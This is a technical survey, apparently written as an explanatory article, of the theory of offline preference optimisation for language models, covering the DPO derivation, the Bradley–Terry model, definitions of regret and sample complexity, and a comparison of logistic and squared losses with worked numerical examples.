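# Regret and sample complexity of offline preference optimisation

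## Preference data and direct preference optimisation

Offline preference optimisation trains a language model on a fixed set of human judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually comes late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. The comparisons shift the model towards the answers that people prefer. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a shortcut for an older two-stage procedure, and most later theory starts from their derivation.

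Researchers studying the theory of offline preference optimisation try to bound two quantities. One is regret, roughly how far the trained model's expected reward falls below that of a better model. The other is the number of comparisons needed to bring regret below a chosen level. Both depend on what a comparison records, how a judgement relates to some underlying reward, and what the training loss fits.

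### The data, and what "offline" means

A comparison record consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person preferred. The preferred response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻, and a dataset contains n such records. Usually, a supervised fine-tuned model generates both responses and a labeller picks one. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used for their dialogue tests, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label. The label doesn't give either response a score or show how strongly the labeller preferred one to the other.

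"Offline" means that the dataset of responses and labels is fixed before training starts. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with on-policy DPO, where the current model writes a fresh batch of pairs, a person or another model judges them, and the next update uses the new batch. An offline learner cannot learn about responses that the dataset lacks, but much training is offline anyway because human feedback is slow and expensive.

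In the theory, a policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each response to a prompt a probability, and the reference policy is the model before preference training. Many theorems assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the data, but with public datasets it often didn't. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, did not have the model that generated the dialogue data, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred responses.

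### From rewards to labels

To learn anything from labels one needs a model of how they arise. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a reward r(x, y) for every response and sets the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, so a reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, that a labeller prefers the better response. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal rewards give 0.5. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the label as a Bernoulli draw with this probability. If a hundred labellers independently judged a pair with a reward difference of 1, about 27 of them would choose the worse response. The model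 already assumes this noise, so the analyst does not have to explain those 27 labels as errors.

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding any amount f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves these probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can recover the absolute level of the reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward "scale-free" for this reason, which is a little loose. The labels do determine the scale, since widening a gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and they leave only the zero point for each prompt undetermined.

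### The objective and its solution

Given a reward, the obvious goal is a policy with high expected reward. In practice the reward is an estimate, reliable mainly for responses like those in the data, and a policy that chases it without restraint can wander off to where the estimate is worthless or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

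J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − τ · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

Here the prompt x comes from a fixed distribution and the response y from the policy π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. Define, for each prompt,

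π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

The sum Z(x) runs over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that π⋆ is optimal, fix a prompt and put reward and penalty under one average, so that the objective is the mean of r(x, y) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). By the definition of π⋆, the reward r(x, y) equals τ log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x). After substitution the reference policy drops out and what remains is

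τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π⋆(·|x)).

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆.

When τ is small, the penalty is weak and the optimal policy can overturn almost any preference in the reference policy, which is fine if the reward is right. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and one has a reward higher by 1. At τ = 1, the optimal policy picks the better response with probability 0.73. At τ = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the probability is 0.88. At τ = 0.1, their default elsewhere, the odds in favour of the better response are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to 1. If the reference policy instead gives the better response a probability of only 1%, the optimal policy picks it 7% of the time at τ = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at τ = 0.1.

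The formula is exact but impractical to compute directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of length 100.

### How DPO avoids the sum

Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards. They take logarithms on both sides, multiply by τ and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x).

The intractable sum is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards between two responses to the same prompt:

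r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = τ log(π⋆(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) + τ log Z(x) − τ log(π⋆(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) − τ log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis of reward fitting would carry over to comparisons between responses to different prompts, but in DPO the reward difference would then still contain τ log Z(x) − τ log Z(x′).

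What survives is an expression for the preference probability in terms of two policies, one known and one wanted. The last step replaces the unknown π⋆ by a trainable policy π_θ with parameters θ, and picks the θ that makes the observed labels most probable. That is maximum likelihood, and it means minimising the DPO loss:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ( τ log(π_θ(y_i⁺|x_i)/π_ref(y_i⁺|x_i)) − τ log(π_θ(y_i⁻|x_i)/π_ref(y_i⁻|x_i)) ).

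The quantity τ log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward. Training usually starts from the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero and every record has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Suppose an update doubles the probability of a preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. At τ = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The predicted probability of the observed label rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach a predicted probability of 0.73 at this τ, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000.

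Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on records that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a simpler loss without it produced summaries that were mostly one word repeated.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not by itself limit which preference probabilities or optimal policies can be represented. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, then every reward function is equivalent to exactly one reward of the form τ log(π/π_ref), where two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. However, the proof allows π to be any policy, and a real model class contains only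 some policies.

### Two-stage training

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does the same job in two stages. First it fits an explicit reward model by maximum likelihood, with the loss −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)). The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise the KL-penalised objective with the fitted reward in place of the true one. This second stage must sample new responses from the policy throughout training, because text is discrete and the objective has no direct gradient. Two-stage training is therefore offline only in the sense that humans don't label these new responses.

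Both procedures maximise the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. They produce the same policy if every reward function and every policy is available, a best fit exists and the optimisation is exact. They can produce different policies when the reward and policy classes are limited, because a simple reward may have a complicated optimal policy, or a complicated reward a simple one. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies this case by using separate feature sets for the reward and the policy.

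PPO also subtracts the penalty explicitly during training, whereas no term of the DPO loss measures the divergence from the reference policy. The link between the DPO loss and the KL objective holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi give this as the reason DPO tends to overfit. DPO still did well in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

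### Log-linear policies

Few theorems cover DPO as people run it on a large network. Most concern log-linear policies:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θ·φ(x, y′)).

The feature map φ turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of d numbers, and training changes only the d weights in θ. Kim and colleagues use a variant that multiplies the reference policy by exp(θ·φ(x, y)), so θ = 0 gives the reference policy.

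The attraction is what happens to the loss. The normalising sum cancels between the two responses, just as Z(x) did. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with weights θ_ref, the loss on one record is

−log σ( τ (θ − θ_ref)·(φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)) ).

This is logistic regression on feature differences. Nika and colleagues write it with the reference policy's contribution as a known offset, which works for any reference policy. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is global, and statisticians know a good deal about the error of such estimates. Different weights can describe the same policy, so *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) requires the weights to sum to zero. It also bounds their length, and other papers impose similar conditions.

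Researchers usually justify fixed features by treating them as the last hidden layer of a pretrained network, with θ as the weights of the layer above. A reward model can be trained this way, by freezing the network and training only the top linear layer. Zhu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the features could also be trained in InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, and that they hold them fixed for simplicity.

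The log-linear assumption fits a language-model policy less well. A language model normalises its probabilities token by token, and each normalising sum depends on the preceding words of the response, so the sums do not cancel between two responses to the same prompt. Even a model with everything frozen except its output layer is therefore not log-linear over whole responses, and full training also changes the features. Chowdhury and colleagues extend their analysis to neural policies whose outputs and first and second derivatives are bounded, but the extended guarantee includes an error term that remains however much data is collected. This term depends on the network's curvature in its parameters, which is zero for log-linear policies. The log-linear results are best read as exact statements about a simplified problem that help identify which quantities matter.

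### What the simplest guarantees assume

The basic theorems share four assumptions.

1. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward function behind all of them.
2. The policy class contains the optimal policy π⋆. For log-linear policies this means that the true reward, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt, is linear in the features.
3. The data have adequate coverage, meaning that their responses vary in every respect that bears on the choice of policy.
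4. Preferences do not change while the data accumulate.

Human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption in at least two ways. Raheja and Pochhi point to cycles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. No assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. Labellers also differ from one another. Suppose half of them see a reward gap of 4 in favour of a response and half see a gap of 2 against it. The average gap is 1, which would mean a preference rate of 0.73 under Bradley–Terry. The actual rate, averaged over labellers, is 0.55, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels would give a gap of about 0.2.

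Whether the second assumption holds can depend on τ. The optimal log-linear weights differ from the reference weights by the reward weights divided by τ, so a weaker penalty moves the optimum further from the reference, and a class that bounds θ may contain the optimum for one τ but not for another. The fourth assumption is easy to overlook because the standard record has no date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that DPO gives an outdated label the same weight as a fresh one, and so in effect treats a change of mind as noise.

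Most of the analyses also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss and that the n records are independent draws. In their sentiment experiment, however, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 25,000 prompts and formed all six pairs, so the 150,000 comparisons shared 100,000 responses and were not independent. They always labelled the response with the higher classifier score as preferred, so the labels had none of the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

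## Two meanings of regret, and what sample complexity counts

"Regret" has more than one meaning in the theory of preference optimisation, and the choice of definition can change the convergence rate for the same algorithm and data. The definitions differ in which policy they compare the learned policy with and in whether they include the KL penalty.

### Regret with and without the penalty

Let π̂ be the learned policy and π° some comparison policy. The regret of π̂, which many papers call its suboptimality gap, is

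Regret(π̂) = E_π°[r(x, y)] − E_π̂[r(x, y)].

Both averages use the true reward and the same distribution of prompts. One natural choice of π° is the policy that always gives the response with the highest reward. Another is π⋆, the policy that maximises the penalised objective J, since DPO and two-stage training are both designed to find it.

Regularised regret counts the penalty too. It is J(π⋆) − J(π̂), and it has a second form that is easier to work with. The calculation that proved π⋆ optimal for a single prompt, averaged over prompts, gives

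J(π̂) = E_x[τ log Z(x)] − τ · E_x[KL(π̂(·|x) ‖ π⋆(·|x))].

For π⋆ itself the divergence is zero, so J(π⋆) is the first term alone. Subtracting gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = τ · E_x[KL(π̂(·|x) ‖ π⋆(·|x))].

So regularised regret is never negative, and it is zero only if the learned policy matches π⋆ on essentially every prompt. If the model class lacks π⋆, the learned policy's gap to the best policy in the class is smaller than its regularised regret by τ times the best policy's divergence from π⋆. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) states the identity for multi-step decisions and credits it to work from 2017 and 2020.

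Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, so nobody can compute its regularised regret, even when the reward is known. But the identity's Z(x) term is the same for every policy, so the difference in J between two trained models equals the difference in their regularised regret. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this fact to justify ranking reinforcement-learning methods by penalised reward.

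### An example with two responses

Suppose again that a prompt has two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, that are equally likely under the reference policy, and let τ = 0.5. If a learner estimates the reward gap as g, its policy picks the better response with probability σ(g/0.5). The true gap of 1 gives 0.881, which is the probability under π⋆.

| Estimated gap | Probability of the better response | Regret against π⋆ | Regret against always picking the better response | Regularised regret |
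|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.769 | 0.112 | 0.231 | 0.024 |
| 1.0 (correct) | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.943 | −0.062 | 0.057 | 0.011 |
| infinite | 1 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.063 |

With an estimate of 0.6, the policy loses 0.112 of reward. It also stays closer to the reference policy, which lowers its penalty by 0.088, so its regularised regret is only 0.024.

With an estimate of 1.4, regret against π⋆ is negative because π⋆ gives up some reward to stay near the reference policy, and a policy that moves further towards the better response earns more. The overshoot does show up in regularised regret, which is positive because the policy's reward is 0.062 higher than that of π⋆ but its penalty is 0.073 higher. Regret against the policy that always picks the better response is never negative, but by that measure even π⋆ has a regret of 0.119, which no amount of data can remove while τ stays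 at 0.5.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proposes another measure, "temperature-zero regret", which is the reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. It is zero for every estimate in the example's table, since they all rank the responses correctly. Kang assumes that the best response beats every other by a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers. Under this assumption, on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to bring the expected temperature-zero regret below ε. Earlier guarantees for the regularised regret of the same fit require on the order of 1/ε. Temperature-zero regret is the relevant measure for someone who uses the reward to pick the best of several candidate answers, since that depends on their order, but someone who samples from the trained policy needs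 accurate probabilities and should look at the regularised regret.

### What a sample-complexity theorem promises

Labels are random, so any method can do badly on an unlucky dataset. Most theorems therefore state that regret stays under some bound with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. The main theorem of Son and colleagues, on preferences that drift, holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, so δ = 0.05 makes it a 90% guarantee. In the part of their bound that comes from label noise, δ appears only inside √((d + log(1/δ))/n), so greater confidence increases this term only slightly. With d = 100 features, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises it by about 2%.

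Other theorems bound regret averaged over datasets. If regret cannot exceed 1, a bound of ε that holds with probability 1 − δ implies an average of at most ε + δ. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, an average of ε implies regret of at most ε/δ with probability 1 − δ. This converse requires regret to be nonnegative, so it applies to regularised regret but not to regret against π⋆, which can be negative.

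The sample complexity of a method is the smallest n at which, with the stated probability, it returns a policy with regret of at most ε on every problem in some class. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a policy ε-optimal if its regularised regret is at most ε. An upper bound gives an n that suffices for one method, while a lower bound gives an n below which every method fails on at least one problem. That problem may be contrived and may differ between methods.

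*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the minimax risk, the lowest average regularised regret that any method can guarantee across a class of problems. The class contains the problems in which π⋆ makes no response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. The bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

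The samples are not always comparisons. In both of these bandit papers, a sample is a single response with a noisy reading of its reward, though Zhao and colleagues extend their results to pairwise comparisons in an appendix. In Liu's paper, a sample is a simulated transition from one state to the next. A reader therefore can't use these sample counts directly to decide how many human judgements to buy, even when the dependence on ε is the same.

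### From a rate to a number of samples

Suppose a theorem bounds regret by A · n^(−a), where A contains every factor that does not depend on n. The bound is at most ε once n reaches (A/ε)^(1/a).

| Rate | Samples for accuracy ε | Factor of extra data to halve ε | Samples if A = 1 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | A/ε | 2 | 100 |
| n^(−1/2) | A²/ε² | 4 | 10,000 |
| n^(−1/4) | A⁴/ε⁴ | 16 | 100 million |

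Anthropic's dialogue dataset has 170,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons and A = 1, a rate of n^(−1/2) gives a bound of about 0.002, and a rate of n^(−1/4) gives a bound of about 0.05. The constant A matters as much as the exponent, because converting the bound into a required number of comparisons raises A to a power set by the exponent. If A doubles, the required number doubles at a rate of 1/n and grows sixteenfold at a rate of n^(−1/4).

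Liu's bound contains a logarithm of the sample size n, so no simple formula gives n, but the logarithm grows so slowly that every large enough n brings the bound below ε. (Papers write Õ instead of O when they leave out logarithmic factors.) The bound applies only above a minimum number of samples, where it is the smaller of A/√n and A²/(τn). Here A² is the cube of the effective number of steps. Only one of the two terms has to fall below ε, so A²/(ε · max(ε, τ)) samples are enough for each pair of state and action. That is of order 1/ε if ε is smaller than τ, and 1/ε² otherwise.

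### Regret summed over rounds

In online learning, regret usually means a sum. A learner who uses policy π_t in round t, for N rounds, has a cumulative regularised regret of

Σ_t [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)],

so the losses of poor early policies stay on the account for good. An offline learner trains once and produces one policy, and there is nothing to add up. Son and colleagues write their regret with a subscript T, which looks like the online convention, but T marks the present time step, the one whose reward counts.

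Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, bound the cumulative regularised regret over N rounds for a learner who chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of actions. It grows at most like log² N when the penalty is strong and like √N, up to logarithmic factors, when the penalty is weak. Dividing by N makes these totals comparable with offline bounds, and gives average regret per round of order log² N/N and N^(−1/2) respectively, again up to logarithmic factors in the second case. Ji, Zhao and colleagues also warn that an algorithm whose regularised regret grows only logarithmically may not have the best possible cumulative regret on reward alone.

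### Why the rates do not line up

Son and colleagues define regret using reward alone, measured against the policy that maximises the penalised objective at the present time step. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the same mixed definition, which it calls "unregularized sub-optimality", for cases where people want to match the regularised policy but care only about the unpenalised cost. Zhao and colleagues include the penalty in regret, as do Ji and colleagues in their offline bandit analysis. Son and colleagues obtain a rate of n^(−1/4), while the bandit papers reach 1/n when the penalty is strong enough. These rates are not directly comparable because they describe different quantities.

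In the two-response example, if the error in the estimated gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.96. Regret against π⋆ then falls from 0.112 to 0.0087, a factor of about 13, while regularised regret falls from 0.024 to 0.00017, a factor of about 140. For small errors, regret against π⋆ is roughly proportional to the error, and regularised regret to its square. So if the error shrinks like n^(−1/2), regret against π⋆ also shrinks like n^(−1/2), but regularised regret shrinks like 1/n.

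A bound on regularised regret does imply a bound on regret. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, gives

Regret against π⋆ ≤ √(regularised regret / (2τ)).

At a fixed τ, a rate of 1/n becomes n^(−1/2), and order 1/ε samples becomes order 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues note that at least order 1/ε² samples are necessary when reward alone is the target. Son and colleagues' n^(−1/4) should therefore be compared with n^(−1/2), and the remaining gap has other causes, such as the drift in their data. There is no conversion in the opposite direction. In the example, the policy that always picks the better response has a regret of −0.119 but a regularised regret of 0.063.

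Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline learner's error in the policy's parameters is at least of order n^(−1/2). The same theorem shows that the KL divergence between π⋆ and the learned policy is at least of order 1/n once n is large. Their headline figure of 1/ε² samples for offline learning refers to the parameter error. Their divergence is KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂), with the policies in the opposite order from the identity above. This direction penalises a policy much more for ruling out responses, and it is infinite for the policy that always picks the better response.

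Even two bounds on regularised regret may not be comparable if they assume different values of τ, because the definition contains τ, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Liu proves that the reference policy is near-optimal when the penalty is very strong. With one response per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the same kind of calculation shows that the reference policy's regularised regret is at most 1/(8τ). At τ = 12.5, the reference policy therefore meets a target of ε = 0.01 with no comparisons.

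At the other extreme, someone may care only about reward and use the penalty as a training device. With k possible responses and a uniform reference policy, π⋆ falls short of the highest reward by up to τ log k. Getting within ε of the highest reward requires shrinking τ along with ε, and Liu notes that this brings back the 1/ε² requirement.

### Reward accuracy

Computing regret requires the true reward, which experimenters rarely have. They usually report reward accuracy instead, the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one. Son and colleagues use it in all their experiments. Reward accuracy is not a form of regret. It ignores the size of reward differences, so estimated differences of 0.6 and 1.4 score the same. Noisy labels also limit how high it can be. If every pair had a true reward difference of 1, the true reward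 itself would agree with only 73% of Bradley–Terry labels.

Accuracy also averages over the pairs in the test set, whereas regret depends on the responses that the learned policy gives. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses and the learned reward orders them perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98%, but with a small τ the policy will almost always give the worst response.

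## How much one comparison reveals: label noise, reward range and choice of loss

A comparison gives the learner one bit, and how much that bit reveals about the reward gap between two responses depends on the size of the gap. Suppose n people independently judge a pair with a true gap of g. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each prefers the better response with probability p = σ(g). The learner observes the share p̂ who did and inverts the logistic function σ to estimate the gap as log(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

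The share p̂ has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the slope of the logistic function at g, which is p(1 − p), gives a standard error of about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)) for the estimated gap.

| True reward gap | Probability that the better response wins | Slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 950 |
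| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

At a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 judgements, and the estimate of the gap depends almost entirely on the number of those wins. In 15,000 labels there are about 100, with an uncertainty of about 10%. A 10% error in the odds shifts the log-odds, which equal the reward gap, by about 0.1.

### From one pair to a dataset

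Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the learner has to pool information across pairs. If the reward has the form θ⋆·φ(x, y), every comparison depends on the same d weights. Let v_i be the feature vector of the first response in record i minus that of the second. Let ℓ_i be 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the true probability that ℓ_i = 1.

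The maximum-likelihood argument compares the noise in the gradient with the curvature of the loss. At the true weights, the gradient is −(1/n) Σ_i (ℓ_i − p_i) v_i, which has mean zero, so any nonzero value comes from label noise. The curvature at any θ is (1/n) Σ_i σ′(θ·v_i) v_i v_iᵀ. If μ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps the model class allows, the curvature is at least μΣ_D, where Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ.

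The fitted weights θ̂ have a loss no higher than that of θ⋆. The curvature makes the loss rise with the squared distance from θ⋆, while the noisy gradient can lower it only in proportion to the distance. The distance from θ̂ to θ⋆ is therefore at most 2/μ times the size of the noisy gradient. No label has a variance above 1/4, so if Σ_D is invertible, the noisy gradient's mean squared size in the matching norm is at most d/(4n). This bounds the root-mean-square error by √(d/n)/μ.

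The distance here is ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ_D, where ‖u‖_Σ means √(uᵀΣu). Its square is the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps over the pairs in the dataset. It may be a poor guide to the error on other pairs, and using it to bound regret requires an assumption about coverage.

Zhu and colleagues prove the high-probability version. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ constant · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(μ²n) + λB² ).

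B bounds the length of the weight vector, and L bounds the length of each feature vector. The term λI makes the matrix invertible, and λ can be zero when the data vary in every direction. Otherwise, setting λ to (d + log(1/δ))/(μ²B²n) keeps the same rate. The lemma generalises a 2015 result by Shah and colleagues, in which every item had its own reward.

Zhu and colleagues set μ to 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which is the slope at a gap of LB. This value looks too large, because two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so reward gaps can reach 2LB. The same paper uses 2LB in the corresponding constant for rankings split into pairs, which include single pairs as a special case. If LB = 2.5, the slope is 0.07 at a gap of LB and 0.0066 at 2LB. Since the bound contains μ², using 2LB raises the implied number of comparisons by a factor of about 110.

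With d = 100 and n = 170,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.024. Leaving out the unknown constant, the error bound is an informative 0.12 if no gap exceeds 1, but a nearly useless 3.6 if gaps can reach 5.

A labeller can also rank K responses at once, as in the training of InstructGPT, where the developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues obtain the same bound for this procedure, where n is now the number of rankings, so the extra pairs do not improve the guarantee. They also show that fitting each ranking as a whole gives a lower variance when n is large. Their finite-sample bound for this method is worse by a factor of K², which they attribute to a loose analysis.

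For DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a similar bound on θ with an additional factor of 1/τ. This factor only reflects units, because implicit reward gaps are τ times gaps in θ·φ. The smallest slope also depends on τ, since a class with bounded weights allows implicit reward gaps of up to 4τLB. They summarise the combined effect as e^τ/τ, which is large when τ is either very small or large.

### The exponential factor

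For large g the slope is close to e^(−g), so a bound with 1/μ² in the squared error grows like e^(2g), where g is now the largest allowed gap. Part of this growth comes from the proof, which combines the largest label noise, found at a gap of 0, with the smallest curvature, found at the largest gap, even though no single pair has both. For one pair with a gap of 5, this combination would require about 570,000 labels instead of 15,000.

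More recent analyses still have an exponential factor. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, bound the squared reward error by an expression containing e^B, where B here is the maximum reward. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, find that the curvature constant for DPO shrinks exponentially with the range of the log-ratios, and note that this dependence is typical of the literature.

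If the only evidence about a gap of 5 is direct comparison of the two responses, a better proof cannot reduce the 15,000 labels by much, because the labels contain too little information. But comparisons with intermediate responses can measure a large gap in steps. Learning a gap of 10 directly takes 2.2 million labels. With three intermediate responses spaced 2.5 apart, about 5,700 labels on each of the four steps, or 23,000 in total, give the same accuracy. At this spacing, the total number of labels grows with the square of the gap. Shared features can have a similar effect, since weights learned from close pairs also determine the gaps between distant ones. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this to some extent by requiring curvature only on average over the data.

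An error in estimating a reward gap also affects the policy less when the gap is large. At τ = 1, with a uniform reference policy and two responses, estimating a gap of 5 as 6 raises the probability of the better response from 0.993 to 0.998.

### Logistic and squared losses

The small slope at large gaps comes from the logistic loss, and other losses need not have it. The best-known alternative is IPO, which applies a squared loss to the same log-ratios as DPO. Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so that τh is the implicit reward gap. The DPO loss on a record is log(1 + e^(−τh)), and the squared loss that Agarwal and colleagues test is (τh − 1)². The second derivative of the squared loss with respect to τh is 2 everywhere.

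Their theorem covers both losses. It starts with a policy π̂ whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by e. Dividing e by the curvature bounds the mean squared error of the reward gaps over the data. A coverage coefficient then extends this bound to the responses that the best policy π⋆ would give, and a last step bounds KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂), which has the two policies in the opposite order from regularised regret. The final bound scales with the square root of e, which is typically of order n^(−1/2) for general policy classes, so the bound on the divergence is of order n^(−1/4). This rate is slow because one argument covers many losses and policy classes. The log-linear argument gives a much faster rate.

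The squared loss gets its curvature partly from estimating a different quantity. If labellers prefer a response with probability p, the logistic loss is lowest at an implicit gap of log(p/(1 − p)), while the squared loss is lowest at 2p − 1, which is much easier to estimate because it never exceeds 1. But the theorem assumes that some policy in the class attains the best value on every pair, and under the Bradley–Terry model the squared loss generally violates this assumption. Suppose response A beats B by a reward of 1 and B beats C by 1. The squared loss then has targets of 0.46 for each of these pairs and 0.76 for A against C. The gaps for the first two pairs must add up to the gap for the third, but 0.46 + 0.46 is 0.92, so no set of rewards meets all three targets. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the preference model behind the squared loss, in which the probability is linear in the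 reward gap, is less realistic.

One experiment tested the logistic and squared losses on summarising Reddit posts, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model already fine-tuned on human summaries. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. At first, the summaries improved at a similar rate with both losses. With the logistic loss, quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak.

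| Loss | Reference normalisation | Mean log-ratio difference at the end | Curvature at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | no | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared (IPO) | yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | no | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The logistic runs used τ = 0.1, so a log-ratio difference of 73.2 is an implicit reward gap of 7.3. At that gap, the logistic function has a slope of 0.00066 and the predicted probability of the observed label is 0.9993. No human labellers agree that often on summaries. With one label per pair, a flexible model can fit nearly every label. The logistic loss keeps falling as the implicit gap grows, whereas the squared loss rises again once the gap passes 1.

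The experiment fits the theory, but it is small. Agarwal and colleagues only suspect that the falling likelihoods caused the collapse, and the low curvature they measured at the end could equally be a result of the collapse or a cause of it. Had training stopped at 2,000 steps, there would have been little difference between the losses.

Dropping the reference policy from the log-ratios changes the target policy. In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 1 and a reference probability of 1% for the better response, the DPO target at τ = 0.5 gives that response a probability of 7%. Without the reference policy, the probability rises to 88%, because the loss no longer accounts for the response's low reference probability. In the summarisation test the effect was modest. With the squared loss, normalising by the reference policy was consistently better. With the logistic loss, the version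 without normalisation was slightly ahead early on but fell well behind after about 5,000 steps, by which time both versions had collapsed.

### Labels flipped at random

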